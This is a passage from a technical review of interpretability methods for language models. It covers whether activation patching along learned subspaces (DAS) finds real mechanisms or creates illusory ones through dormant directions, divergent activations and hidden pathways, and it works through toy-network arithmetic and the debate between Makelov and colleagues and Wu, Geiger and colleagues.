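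A patch along v from source s into u adds (v·(s − u))Wv. If a equals that vector and b·u = 1, the edit and the patch make exactly the same change at that token. Every patch along one direction of the hidden vector therefore has a matching rank-one edit. The edit also acts at every other token, but Makelov and colleagues found negligible differences in the model's predictions when they compared the two.

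Conversely, they started from real ROME edits and found that, in layers 20 to 35, they could closely approximate the edits by setting an activation's coordinate along one direction to zero, with a suitable scale. They scored each intervention by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved. When they removed the nullspace part of the direction, every score fell below 0.001.

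This may explain why Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that ROME could change a fact by editing layers where other tests suggested the model didn't store it. An edit needs a hidden vector that identifies the subject and later layers that respond to what the edit writes. Neither requires the original fact to be in the edited layer, so a successful edit doesn't show that the layer held the fact. Using a dormant direction isn't a fault in the edit, because editing is meant to change the model. The evidence for this explanation is partly indirect, because the dependence on the nullspace was measured in the approximations rather than in the edits.

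Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar problem with attention heads. They used probes to choose 16 heads, out of Alpaca's 1,024, that seemed to represent whether an answer was true. Adding a difference-in-means vector at those heads made the model's answers more truthful and informative than doing the same at 16 random heads, which seems to confirm that the chosen heads are special.

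The difference largely disappeared when Wang and Veitch optimised the edits by training rank-one changes to the heads' outputs to favour truthful answers. Training these edits at the chosen heads worked about as well as training them at all the heads, but training them at random heads often worked just as well. Of 24 single heads picked at random, 5 were enough on their own, and none of the 5 had a high probe accuracy. Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit is little or no evidence of where a model represents something. They didn't separate their edits into read and unread parts, so dormant directions are only one possible reason for the result.

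### Between a faithful direction and a dormant one

The construction treats directions as either disconnected or dormant, but trained networks seldom divide so neatly. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, give a formula that covers the cases in between. Let Δ be the source activation minus the base activation, and let w be the gradient of the output, which says how strongly the output responds to a small change in each direction. To a first approximation,

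effect of patching along a unit vector d = (w·d)(d·Δ)

effect of replacing the whole activation = w·Δ

The first effect is largest when d points halfway between w and Δ, where it equals

½(w·Δ + |w||Δ|)

If w and Δ are perpendicular, replacing the whole activation has no effect, but patching along the direction halfway between them still has an effect of ½|w||Δ|. This is Makelov and colleagues' construction, with Δ as the disconnected direction and w as the dormant one. If the angle θ between w and Δ is less than 90°, patching along the direction with the largest effect has ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times the effect of replacing the whole activation, which is 1.5 times at 60° and about 3.4 times at 80°. The two effects are equal only when w and Δ point the same way.

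The formula is exact for the toy network because the network is linear. With Δ = (4, 0, 4) and w = (0, 2, 1), replacing the whole hidden vector changes the output by 4, while patching along the direction with the largest effect changes it by 8.3. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 also changes it by 4. As Tanyel and Ayvaz note, comparing this direction's effect with that of the whole activation would therefore not expose the direction, although the same comparison does expose the one in MLP layer 8.

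A patch can have too large an effect even when its direction wasn't found by training. Tanyel and Ayvaz patched the residual stream of six small models at many layers and positions, on tasks other than indirect object identification. Summed over all layers and positions, patching along the difference in means had 0.88 times the effect of replacing the whole activation, and patching along the average gradient had 0.93 times the effect. Patching along the direction halfway between them had 2.11 times the effect. The difference in means comes from how the inputs differ and the gradient from what the network responds to, so the excess arises from mixing the two.

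They also looked for places where patching a learned direction works but patching the whole activation doesn't. Across 78 tasks, the change in the input could reach 18,221 combinations of layer and position. At 4,300 of them, a DAS direction had a significant effect, while replacing the whole activation, alone or together with one other part of the sentence, had no significant positive effect. Most of these effects were small. The median was 4% of the effect of changing the entire input, and nine in ten were below 43%.

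These cases are in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues recommend looking for subspaces because it is less prone to the problem than an MLP layer. They reason that the stream is a bottleneck, so no signal at the patched token can bypass the patch. But it is a bottleneck only for that token, and later layers can also take information from other tokens. Holding the attention weights at their base-run values removed 75% of the summed effect at the 4,300 places. The patches there therefore worked mostly by changing where later layers attend, which is a different route from the nullspace of an MLP layer.

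### What this means for principal components

Principal component analysis, unlike DAS, doesn't use the output, so nothing in the method favours the halfway direction. Results on the grammar benchmark CausalGym show this difference, although Tanyel and Ayvaz found that its released code swaps the token positions of the base and source, which affects 19 of its 29 tasks. On the ten unaffected tasks, patching the DAS direction had a larger effect than patching the whole activation in all 90 comparisons, while the other methods did so in only 76 of 600. With the code corrected, the difference in means and the probes came close to the whole activation on the 19 affected tasks, so the published scores for those simple methods are too low. The first principal component still did badly on most of those tasks.

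The way principal components are defined also gives some protection against this problem. A direction along which the activations never vary is a component with zero variance, and it is perpendicular to all the others. The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 therefore can't be a principal component of the toy network's activations. The first component is (1, 0, 1)/√2, and patching it copies the whole hidden vector because the activations vary only along it.

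More generally, suppose the base and source are random inputs from the data used to compute the components. For any unit vector r, patching along component vᵢ moves the activation along r by an average squared distance of 2λᵢ(vᵢ·r)², where λᵢ is the variance of that component. Two random inputs already differ along r by an average squared distance of

2λ₁(v₁·r)² + 2λ₂(v₂·r)² + …

The movement from the patch is one term of this sum, so on average, patching a component can't move an activation further along any direction than ordinary inputs differ along it. Patching along the misleading direction in the toy network exceeds this limit, because it moves h₂ by 2 even though h₂ is the same for all ordinary inputs.

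The protection depends on computing the components from the same data used for patching. Suppose a network reads only the second of two coordinates, so y = h₂. Across general text, both coordinates have variance 10 and their covariance is 6, so the first component is (1, 1)/√2 and has 80% of the variance. Suppose two test sentences differ by 4 in the first coordinate and not at all in the second. Patching the first component adds (2, 2) and changes the output by 2, while replacing the whole activation leaves the output unchanged. The second coordinate is dormant on these sentences, but the patch changes it because the component, computed on other text, combines it with the first coordinate, which the network ignores.

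*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) splits activations into subspaces that share little mutual information, so the coordinates in one reveal little about those in another. It argues that this should avoid the problem, because a misleading direction is strongly related to the rest of the activation. The reasoning is sound if the subspaces are fully independent, since combining one part of the source with the rest of the base then gives the kind of activation the network could produce itself. Principal components are only uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition. Independence doesn't establish whether the network uses a direction, though. In the toy network, h₃ carries the signal even though h₁ completely determines it.

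Even when patching a component has the right effect, the component may mix directions that affect the network's output with directions that don't. For example, half of the squared length of (1, 0, 1)/√2 is in h₁, which has no effect. In an MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, a component unrelated to the output matrix would on average have three quarters of its squared length in the nullspace, so a plot of it could mostly show variation that doesn't reach later layers. A researcher can use the rowspace test here too, by patching the component, then only its rowspace part, and seeing whether the effect remains.

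The residual stream has no single output matrix, and it contains both strongly and weakly read directions. *Which the Eye Fears* (Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of each weight matrix acts on the few coordinates with massive activations in three Llama models and one Qwen model. In the layers that read these coordinates least, the attention value matrices typically gave them only about 30% to 40% of the average squared weight. The query and MLP input matrices also read them weakly, while the key matrices gave them nearly the same weight as other coordinates.

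Massive activations can dominate the first principal component, as Delisle and Tan found in Pythia-160M. If later matrices in that model respond as weakly to the massive coordinates as they do in the Llama and Qwen models, most of the variation along its first component is in the coordinates that affect those matrices least. A patch could then take a large difference from those coordinates and change behaviour through a small part of the component to which later layers respond more strongly.

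## Is this an illusion or a fact about distributed representations?

Makelov and colleagues call the layer 8 result an illusion because patching one direction makes the MLP layer seem to carry the order of the names, while replacing the layer's whole hidden vector shows no such role. Wu, Geiger and colleagues objected in January 2024 in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They accept most of the measurements but think the tests used to call the result an illusion would also reject good explanations. Wu and Geiger had helped develop DAS, the method that found the direction.

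### Can a faithful direction fail the rowspace test?

The rowspace test removes the part of a direction that the next matrix maps to zero (its nullspace component) and checks whether the patch still works. Wu, Geiger and colleagues point out that a network's natural activations need not be perpendicular to the nullspace of later weights. A direction that really carries a variable may therefore also have a nullspace component, and removing it may weaken the patch.

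Their counterexample uses the toy network with hidden vector (x, 0, x) and output 2h₂ + h₃. Everyone agrees that h₃, the direction (0, 0, 1), passes the signal to the output. The rowspace consists of the multiples of (0, 2, 1), and the part of (0, 0, 1) inside it is (0, 0.4, 0.2). With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, patching with this shorter vector works as follows:

1. Its product with the hidden vector is 0.2 for the base and 1 for the source.
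2. The difference, 0.8, times the vector is (0, 0.32, 0.16).
3. Adding this to the base raises the output by 2 × 0.32 + 0.16 = 0.8, from 1 to 1.8.

The full patch raises the output by 4, so only 20% of the effect remains. The same calculation leaves 40% for the supposedly illusory direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, so the faithful direction looks worse than the illusory one by this test.

But the loss comes entirely from the length of the vector. A patch uses the vector twice, once to measure the difference between the inputs and once to make the change, so shortening it to a fraction ℓ of its length multiplies the effect by ℓ². The two rowspace parts have squared lengths of 0.2 and 0.4, which are exactly the shares that survive. In a footnote, Wu, Geiger and colleagues say that rescaling the part to length one makes matters worse. The arithmetic shows the opposite:

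| Direction | Output after full patch | Rowspace part, not rescaled | Rowspace part, rescaled to length one |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

After rescaling, both directions pass. The rowspace has only one dimension, so their components in it rescale to the same vector, (0, 2, 1)/√5, and must give the same result. The toy network therefore can't show whether the rowspace test separates faithful directions from illusory ones.

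In a real MLP layer the rowspace has hundreds of dimensions, and rescaling resolves the objection in at least one important case. Suppose two inputs differ only by a distance D along a direction v. Patching along v changes the output of the layer's matrix W by D·Wv. If the rowspace part of v has length ℓ, the inputs differ by ℓD along that part rescaled to unit length, and W maps the rescaled part to Wv/ℓ. The change is again D·Wv, so a large nullspace part alone doesn't make a direction fail the test.

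Makelov and colleagues describe their test as patching the subspace that the rowspace part spans, which amounts to rescaling that part. In layer 8, the effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%, or 29% of its original size. Even without rescaling, a direction of the kind just described would have kept about 56% of its effect, the square of the rowspace part's length of 0.75, if the logits respond in proportion. The counterexample therefore doesn't explain the layer 8 result. But real inputs also differ in other directions, which can raise or lower the effect of the rowspace part, so a failed test is not proof by itself.

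### Choosing different axes

Wu, Geiger and colleagues also question whether the toy network has a single correct description. Its hidden vector can be written in other coordinates. If we keep h₃ but replace the first two axes with (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (−1, 1, 0)/√2, the three coordinates contribute x, −x and x to the output. The network still computes the same function, but the "illusory" direction is now an ordinary coordinate that carries the input and affects the output, with its contribution canceled by the second coordinate.

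Makelov and colleagues had made a similar observation themselves. They use these axes:

- d₁ = (1, 1, 0)/√2
- d₂ = (−1, 1, −2)/√6
- d₃ = (−1, 1, 1)/√3

Along d₁ the activation is x/√2, and the output multiplies it by √2. Along d₂ the activation varies, but the output does not depend on it. Along d₃ the activation is always zero, although changing it would change the output. The network has the same form as before, with the illusory direction in place of h₃.

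On these axes, the old faithful direction, h₃, looks illusory because it equals −0.82d₂ + 0.58d₃, a mixture of a disconnected direction and a dormant one. Patching the whole plane that d₂ and d₃ span gives the hidden vector (3, −2, 5) and leaves the output at 1, even though h₃ lies in that plane. Patching h₁ and h₂ together exposed the illusory direction in the same way. In the toy network, this test can therefore make either direction look illusory if a suitable plane is chosen.

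Makelov and colleagues answer that there is less freedom to change axes in real networks. In GPT-2, h₁ and h₂ correspond to the hidden vector of the MLP layer, and h₃ corresponds to the residual stream that bypasses the layer. The axes d₂ and d₃ mix all three coordinates, so a similar change of axes in GPT-2 would have to mix an MLP layer with the residual stream. They think this would make explanations less simple and less principled, because attention heads and MLP layers seem to do different jobs. Tasks that manipulate text in the prompt often rely mainly on attention heads, while MLP layers are involved in recalling facts. They acknowledge that the word "illusory" would be much harder to defend if researchers could freely mix components.

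This is a good answer to the second set of axes, but not to the first. The axes that Wu, Geiger and colleagues chose mix only h₁ and h₂, which correspond to parts of the same MLP layer. Described this way, the layer contains two signals that cancel, and they cross no component boundary.

### Two signals that cancel

Makelov and colleagues accept that their experiments are compatible with cancelling signals. Cancellation also occurs elsewhere in language models. For example, the indirect object circuit includes "negative" heads that make the right answer less likely.

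They still consider it the less likely explanation of the layer 8 result. It would be odd for training to produce two strong signals that cancel almost exactly, and by their argument such a pair should exist in every MLP layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream. It would be surprising if all those layers took part in the task, since the circuits researchers have found usually involve few components. The experiment with random weights is stronger evidence, because a random layer can't have learned to encode the order of names in two opposing ways.

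Tanyel and Ayvaz give a geometric reason to doubt that the opposing signal is a separate mechanism. In their example, the source and base differ by 1 in only the first of two coordinates, and the output is the sum of the two coordinates. Replacing the whole activation raises the output by 1. Patching along a direction 22.5° from the first axis raises it by 1.207, while patching along the perpendicular direction lowers it by 0.207. The first of these two patches raises the second coordinate by 0.354, and the perpendicular patch lowers it by the same amount. The perpendicular patch has a negative effect only because it changes the second coordinate, which is the same in the source and base.

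The toy network works the same way, since the patches along (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (1, −1, 0)/√2 move h₂ up by 2 and down by 2. Whether inputs differ along a direction doesn't depend on the choice of axes, so checking this seems to be a way to identify the illusory direction without assuming that some coordinates are special.

However, if applied consistently, this argument also counts against h₃, which differs from the illusory direction only in degree. The toy network's activations vary only along (1, 0, 1). Patching h₃ adds (0, 0, 4), the sum of (2, 0, 2) and (−2, 0, 2). Ordinary inputs produce the first change but never the second. Each contributes 2 to the output, so half of the effect comes from the second change. Patching the illusory direction adds (2, 2, 0), which splits in the same way into (1, 0, 1) and (1, 2, −1). These contribute 1 and 3, so three quarters of the effect comes from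 a change that ordinary inputs never produce.

Layer 8 is a clearer case than the toy network because replacing its whole hidden vector doesn't push the model towards the wrong name at all. In the toy network, the same replacement has the full effect because the vector includes h₃, the path that bypasses the layer. Makelov and colleagues' argument is strong if one treats the MLP layer as a unit separate from the residual stream, and weak otherwise.

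### Accuracy or logits

The two sides also disagree about whether there is an effect to explain. Patching the learned direction in layer 8 made the model prefer the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases. Wu, Geiger and colleagues repeated the experiment and got about 4%, compared with 70% for a direction in the residual stream. They conclude that the MLP layer carries hardly any information about the order of the names, and that the low interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is therefore the correct result.

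Makelov and colleagues don't expect one component to reverse the answer, so they rely instead on the fractional logit difference decrease (FLDD), which was 46.7%. If the effects were additive, three such components would reverse the answer.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues object that a ratio can make a trivial change look large. Suppose a patch lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025, and the other name has the rest of the probability. The logit difference then falls from 0.02 to 0.01, an FLDD of 50%, although the model's behaviour has hardly changed.

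The example shows that FLDD needs to be read alongside the original logit difference, but GPT-2 is far from that situation. Its average logit difference on these sentences is about 3.3, which gives the right name 96% of the two names' combined probability. Removing 46.7% of that difference lowers the share to about 85%, which is a real change in the output even though the right name is still more likely.

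Accuracy has the opposite weakness, since it can be 0% even for a head that carries the signal. In the replication, Wu, Geiger and colleagues trained DAS on each attention head in layer 8 separately and got an IIA of 0% every time. Yet heads 6 and 10 are among the S-Inhibition heads that carry the signal in the original circuit, and leaving either of them out of a search over all the heads lowered the accuracy more than leaving out any other head. Together, these two heads scored less than 20%, while the output of the whole attention layer reached about 48%.

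A score near zero can therefore mean that a component carries nothing or that it carries only part of a signal. The MLP layer's 4% is consistent with either, but other results distinguish between them, such as the negligible effect of replacing the layer's whole hidden vector.

Accuracy can also hide effects that are too large. Tanyel and Ayvaz patched DAS directions in the last state before the output, for many combinations of model and task. In 1,103 of these combinations, the patch moved the logits further than replacing the whole state did, but its accuracy was also significantly higher in only 555 of them. When a patch already gives the source's answer on every pair, moving the logits further can't raise accuracy.

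Neither side insists on a single measure. Makelov and colleagues report both measures, and Wu, Geiger and colleagues welcome measures based on logits or on the whole distribution of predictions. But the replication by Wu, Geiger and colleagues reports only accuracy, so it confirms the 4.2% and not the 46.7%.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues also object to plots of how activations spread along the two parts of the direction, because such correlations can't establish what causes the output. That is true, and the evidence about causes comes from the patches. But a plot is a reasonable way to check how much a supposedly dormant direction varies between ordinary inputs.

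### Directions trained on one pair of facts

The criticism of the factual recall experiment is harder to answer. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Wu, Geiger and colleagues say they would not endorse this design.

A single pair can't distinguish an algorithm that looks up the location of the source's landmark from one that always answers "Rome", because both would answer "Rome" after the patch. DAS may have found a direction that only pushes the model towards that word. Overfitting is another problem, because a direction in an MLP layer of GPT-2 XL has 6,400 entries and one pair of facts constrains them very little. Wu, Geiger and colleagues expect that the directions would not work for other facts, though they didn't test this.

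The objection doesn't undermine the narrower finding that such directions exist, because one example is enough to show this. The comparison with model editing also still holds, since an edit normally targets one fact. But the experiment can't show how often a researcher who trained on many facts and tested on new ones would run into the problem.

The same criticism doesn't apply to the indirect object experiment, because Wu, Geiger and colleagues trained their direction on 200 pairs and also tested it on an unseen sentence template.

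### The version published in 2024

The first version of the study had three authors, who thanked Atticus Geiger for his objections to its framing and for help with parts of the text. The version published at the ICLR 2024 conference lists him as a fourth author, so he co-wrote both the study and the reply to it.

The published version still has "illusion" in its title, and it keeps the figures for layer 8 and the prediction that the problem is common. Two passages are now closer to the critics' view. The introduction says that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset, which fits the objection about single pairs of facts. A caption to the toy network says that anyone who patches arbitrary subspaces is "forced to consider" the version with rotated axes "analytically identical" to the original.

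The published version omits the long defence of the word "illusion" and the argument that components are the right units. This may be due to lack of space rather than a change of mind, because it refers readers to the full text. It also introduces an error in the caption to its main table, which says that a higher FLDD means a less successful patch and that 100% means no change. Under the definition in the text, as in the first version, 0% means no change and higher values mean more successful patches.

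### What remains in dispute

Both sides accept that the order of the names is mainly available in the residual stream after layer 8, that attention heads put it there, and that DAS can find a direction for it. They also agree that an effect on the output doesn't identify a unique structure inside the network. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream and testing more than a direction's effect on the output. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* follows this advice.

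The remaining disagreement is about what to call an effect that a patch can produce but the component doesn't produce on ordinary inputs. Makelov and colleagues think the patch creates a variable instead of finding one. Wu, Geiger and colleagues would regard a well-supported case as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion".

Comparing a patch with the replacement of the whole activation measures how much of an effect the network produces by itself, which is none in the layer 8 MLP. Tanyel and Ayvaz acknowledge that this doesn't settle the question. In the residual stream, the learned direction has an FLDD of 140.7%, against 123.6% for the whole activation, so even a direction that both sides regard as a success has a somewhat larger effect than the network's own. Tanyel and Ayvaz suggest looking for inputs that activate a dormant pathway without any patch. If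 some ordinary sentence made the layer 8 MLP write the signal that the Name Mover heads read, the pathway would be part of what the network does, even though it is inactive on the sentences tested so far.

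## What if the intervention puts the network in a state it never reaches?

Patching along a dormant direction is one way to give a network an activation that it would not compute by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) study this problem in general in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, and call a patched activation divergent if it lies outside the distribution of activations that the network produces on its own. A divergent activation may or may not spoil an experiment, depending on whether later layers respond to the unnatural part and on what the experimenter wants to conclude.

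### How patching leaves the natural distribution

Suppose a network's natural activations fill a disc of radius r centred at the origin. The source activation is at the right-hand edge, (r, 0), and the base activation is at the top, (0, r). Patching the source's first coordinate into the base gives (r, r), which is √(r² + r²) = √2 r from the centre. This is about 41% farther out than the edge of the disc, although each coordinate taken separately occurs in natural activations.

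Choosing other axes doesn't help, because a disc has the same shape in every orientation. Grant and colleagues prove that patching coordinates always keeps activations within a set only if the set contains every combination of the values its coordinates can take. Among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition. For a ball, an ellipse or a tilted box, patching between some pair of natural activations gives a result outside the shape.

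They then tested three common interventions in language models: adding a difference in means, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and Boundless DAS on the price comparison task. Each edited activation was meant to imitate a particular natural one. They compared the edited and natural sets by earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the points of one set must move to turn it into the other. For all three interventions, this distance was larger than when they compared natural activations with each other.

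If an activation counts as natural only when some prompt produces it exactly, almost every edit is divergent. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under mild assumptions about a model's initialisation and training, adding a steering vector almost surely produces activations that no prompt can reproduce. Prompts can produce only countably many activations in a continuous space, so an edit has essentially no chance of matching one exactly. A more useful test is whether an edited activation differs from natural ones in a way that affects later layers.

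### Harmless and harmful divergence

Grant and colleagues call divergence harmless when it doesn't affect later computation. The simplest case is a change in the nullspace of the next weight matrix. In non-linear networks, other changes can be harmless too. Suppose two coordinates normally rise together, taking the values (1, 1) on some inputs and (5, 5) on others, and later layers use only the sign of the second. Patching the second coordinate can give (5, 1), a combination that never occurs naturally, but its sign and therefore the output stay the same. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) describes "activation plateaus" in language models, regions around natural activations in which a small change in an early layer has little effect on a late one.

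Divergence is harmful when it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a unit, direction or sub-circuit that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after the intervention. It can also cause changes in behaviour that appear only in contexts the experimenter didn't test.

Whether a given divergence is harmful depends on the claim being made. In their conference slides, Grant and colleagues contrast claiming to have found *a* pathway that does something with claiming to have found *the* pathway that does it. A patch that works through a hidden pathway supports only the weaker claim. Even a change in the nullspace can matter. If a row of weights is (1, −1) and the patch adds (1, 1), the two changes cancel and the row's output stays the same. But each weight's contribution has changed, so the patch would mislead someone studying what the individual weights do. An experimenter may also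 want to push activations along a subspace on purpose, to test whether the network ignores it.

### A unit that only the patch activates

Grant and colleagues built a small network to show how a successful patch can rely on a hidden pathway. Its activation has four coordinates, which feed three hidden units. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero:

u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

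u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is u₁ + u₂ + u₃, and the network outputs "class A" if the score is positive and "class B" otherwise. Each class has two natural activations, which average (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for class A and (0, 0, 1, 0.5) for class B, so the mean difference is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The table shows what happens when the experimenter adds this difference to the class-B activations.

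| Activation | Coordinates | Hidden units | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 | A |
| A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 | A |
| B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | B |
| B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | B |
| B, case 1, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 | A |
| B, case 2, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 | A |

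The patch works in both cases, so its accuracy is 100%, but accuracy doesn't measure which hidden units it works through. In case 1 it works only through the third unit, which is silent on all four natural inputs. In case 2 it works through the first unit, which the network also uses for one of the natural class-A inputs.

An extension of the network shows how a patch can have effects that appear only in some contexts. It adds a third class, C, and a number c that represents the context. The network now gives the answer with the highest of three values, with ties going to A:

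- A: u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃
- B: 0.25
- C: u₃ + c − 1

For the patched case 1, these values are 0.25, 0.25 and c − 0.5, so the network answers A until c exceeds 0.75 and C after that. On natural inputs, u₃ is zero and the network answers C only if c exceeds 1.25. At c = 1, the patched network answers C, although no natural input produces that answer. An experimenter who tested the patch only at c = 0 would see the expected answer and have no reason to suspect this. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend testing interventions in several contexts and reporting any divergence outside the nullspace.

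### A loss that favours natural activations

Their proposed remedy changes how DAS learns its subspace. After a successful patch, the activation should have particular values of the hypothesised variables. For instance, the amount in the price task might now be above the lower limit and below the upper one. The experimenter collects natural activations from inputs with those same values and averages them to get a target h*. The counterfactual latent loss penalises the difference between the patched activation ĥ and this target:

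L = ½|ĥ − h*|² − ½ cos(ĥ, h*)

The first term measures distance, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. Grant and colleagues added this loss, with an adjustable weight, to the usual Boundless DAS loss. Small weights reduced the divergence without lowering IIA.

They also tested a version of the loss that compares only the parts of the two activations inside the subspaces assigned to variables. The synthetic activations in this test had 18 coordinates. Two determined which of ten classes an input belonged to, and the other 16 were noise. Training on the network's outputs, as DAS normally does, gave an earth mover's distance of 0.032 along the two informative coordinates and an IIA of 99.7%. Training on the new loss alone gave a distance of 0.007 and an IIA of 99.9%. Much of the divergence under normal DAS training was therefore avoidable, even though its accuracy was almost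 as high.

Lower divergence also went with better transfer. In another experiment, they learned the subspaces on four classes and tested them on four others, with one group more closely spaced than the other. The new loss again did better than the usual one. Over 30 training runs, divergence during training accounted for 73% of the variance in IIA on the new classes, and IIA fell by about 3.4 percentage points for each additional 0.1 of distance. The runs used different losses, though, so part of this relationship may come from the choice of loss rather than from divergence.

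The target can also be a poor model of natural behaviour. In the ReLU network, the average of the two class-A activations is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which scores 0, so the network assigns it to class B. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that reducing the distance makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out.

### Distance is a poor guide to mechanism

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how well distance identifies such cases. They planted hidden pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5 7B. Some pathways were new units, and others added input to existing neurons. All were inactive on every test prompt, so the models answered as before. After each successful intervention, the researchers switched the pathways off. If the answer reverted, the intervention had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

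One task used prompts such as "The king from Paris said that", which should continue with "he". When one success through a planted pathway and one genuine success were picked at random on this task, the planted one was further from the nearest natural activation only 21% to 46% of the time, depending on the model and type of pathway. Chance would be 50%, so the misleading interventions tended to look more natural than the genuine ones. On the other task, subject–verb agreement, the figure never exceeded 62%. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, typical-looking change can be enough to change the network's choice through a planted pathway, whereas genuine successes often need a larger one.

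They had more success looking at later layers. For each later MLP neuron, they recorded its range of values on natural inputs that led to the same answer. They then repeated the intervention while keeping these neurons within their ranges, and measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. This measure ranked wrong-mechanism successes above genuine ones 82% to 100% of the time when the pathways pushed individual neurons outside their usual ranges. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the figure fell to between 39% and 70% in the three larger models. First projecting the later activations onto nearby natural ones helped in most of these cases, but not all.

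DAS tended to use the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, when the pathways pushed neurons out of range, 81% to 100% of its successes depended on them. In GPT-2 Small, Liu and Chen added a penalty for unnatural activations in later layers, which cut this share from nearly all to under 5%. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%, so the search could find the model's own mechanism when the penalty discouraged it from using the planted pathways.

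These results show what can happen when a network has a convenient hidden pathway, but they don't measure how often networks have one. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied heavily on neurons outside their natural ranges. But when planted pathways kept every neuron in its natural range, the same test detected at most 2.6% of the successes that used them, so it would miss most natural pathways of that kind.

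Liu and Chen also ran DAS with both the first principal component and the ordinary DAS direction excluded. In Pythia-6.9B, patching still succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples, depending on the task, and none of the 2,232 successes relied heavily on out-of-range neurons. This suggests that the variables extend beyond the first component. In Qwen2.5 7B, however, 49 of the 154 successes on subject–verb agreement relied heavily on out-of-range neurons. Liu and Chen treat these only as candidates for hidden pathways, because nobody knows the model's true mechanism.

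Simple summaries of distance can be even less informative than the nearest-neighbour measure. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that patched and steered activations in Gemma 3 had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals and lengths within 10% of them. But natural activations at the same positions typically had similarities of 0.997 or more to each other. Because activations from any two inputs have so much in common, cosine similarity is almost insensitive to the part that distinguishes them. Length is no safer as a check, since Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that patching along one direction can activate a hidden pathway even though it never moves an activation further than replacing it entirely with the source would.

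### Patching within a principal subspace

Principal components avoid one common source of divergence because they are uncorrelated with each other. If the base and source are independent random draws, patching removes any correlation between the patched coordinates and the rest. For example, if two coordinates each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, their difference has variance 2 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.2. Patching the first coordinate from a random source raises that variance tenfold, to 2.

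Principal components are uncorrelated over the data used to compute them, so patching a principal subspace between random inputs from that data preserves the mean and covariance matrix of the activations. If the activations followed a multivariate normal distribution, the patched activations would follow the same distribution, because uncorrelated parts of such a distribution are independent.

The guarantees are weaker for real activations. As with dormant directions, the protection fails if the components come from different data than the patched inputs. Even on the same data, components can depend on each other without being correlated. If activations are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, their two coordinates are uncorrelated, but each determines the other up to its sign. Patching the first coordinate from (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), well outside the circle. Comparing means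 and covariances would not detect this.

A better check is to project the patched activation back towards natural ones and see whether the effect survives. Grant and colleagues propose doing this locally:

1. Find the natural activations of the intended class that are closest to the patched one.
2. Compute the principal components of these neighbours and project the patched activation onto the subspace they span around the neighbours' mean.
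3. Add the part that the projection removed to many other natural activations, and check whether the output changes.

If it never changes, they classify the divergence as harmless. The projection has to be local because the space spanned by the whole dataset's top components may include states the network never reaches. In the circle example, the plane of the top two components contains (1, 1), so projecting onto that plane leaves the point unchanged. Projecting onto the line that best fits the nearest points gives roughly (0.71, 0.71), which is back on the circle.

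The check can also reject legitimate effects. In the ReLU network, projecting either patched activation onto the line through the two class-A activations gives the average of those two activations, and the answer returns to B. Grant and colleagues take this as confirmation that the flip in case 1 came from divergence, but the projection also undoes the effect in case 2, which used an ordinary unit. The average is the only point between the two class-A activations that scores zero, so a slightly different projection would have restored the answer A. When an effect disappears after projection, it is worth checking which later units had changed before attributing the effect to a hidden pathway.

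### Interventions that follow a curve

If natural activations lie on a curve, an experimenter can move them along the curve instead of in a straight line. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, using Llama 3.1 8B and questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" The activations for the seven answers form a loop. If the loop were a perfect circle with evenly spaced days, the midpoint of a straight line from Tuesday to Friday would be only 22% of the radius from the centre. That point would be far from every day, even though the whole line lies in the principal subspace.

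The researchers reduced the activations to 64 principal components, averaged them for each answer (a day), and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then replaced the model's activation with each of a series of points between the averages for two days, either along the curve or along a straight line. The most likely answer passed through the intermediate days in order along the curve, but probability jumped between non-adjacent days along the straight line.

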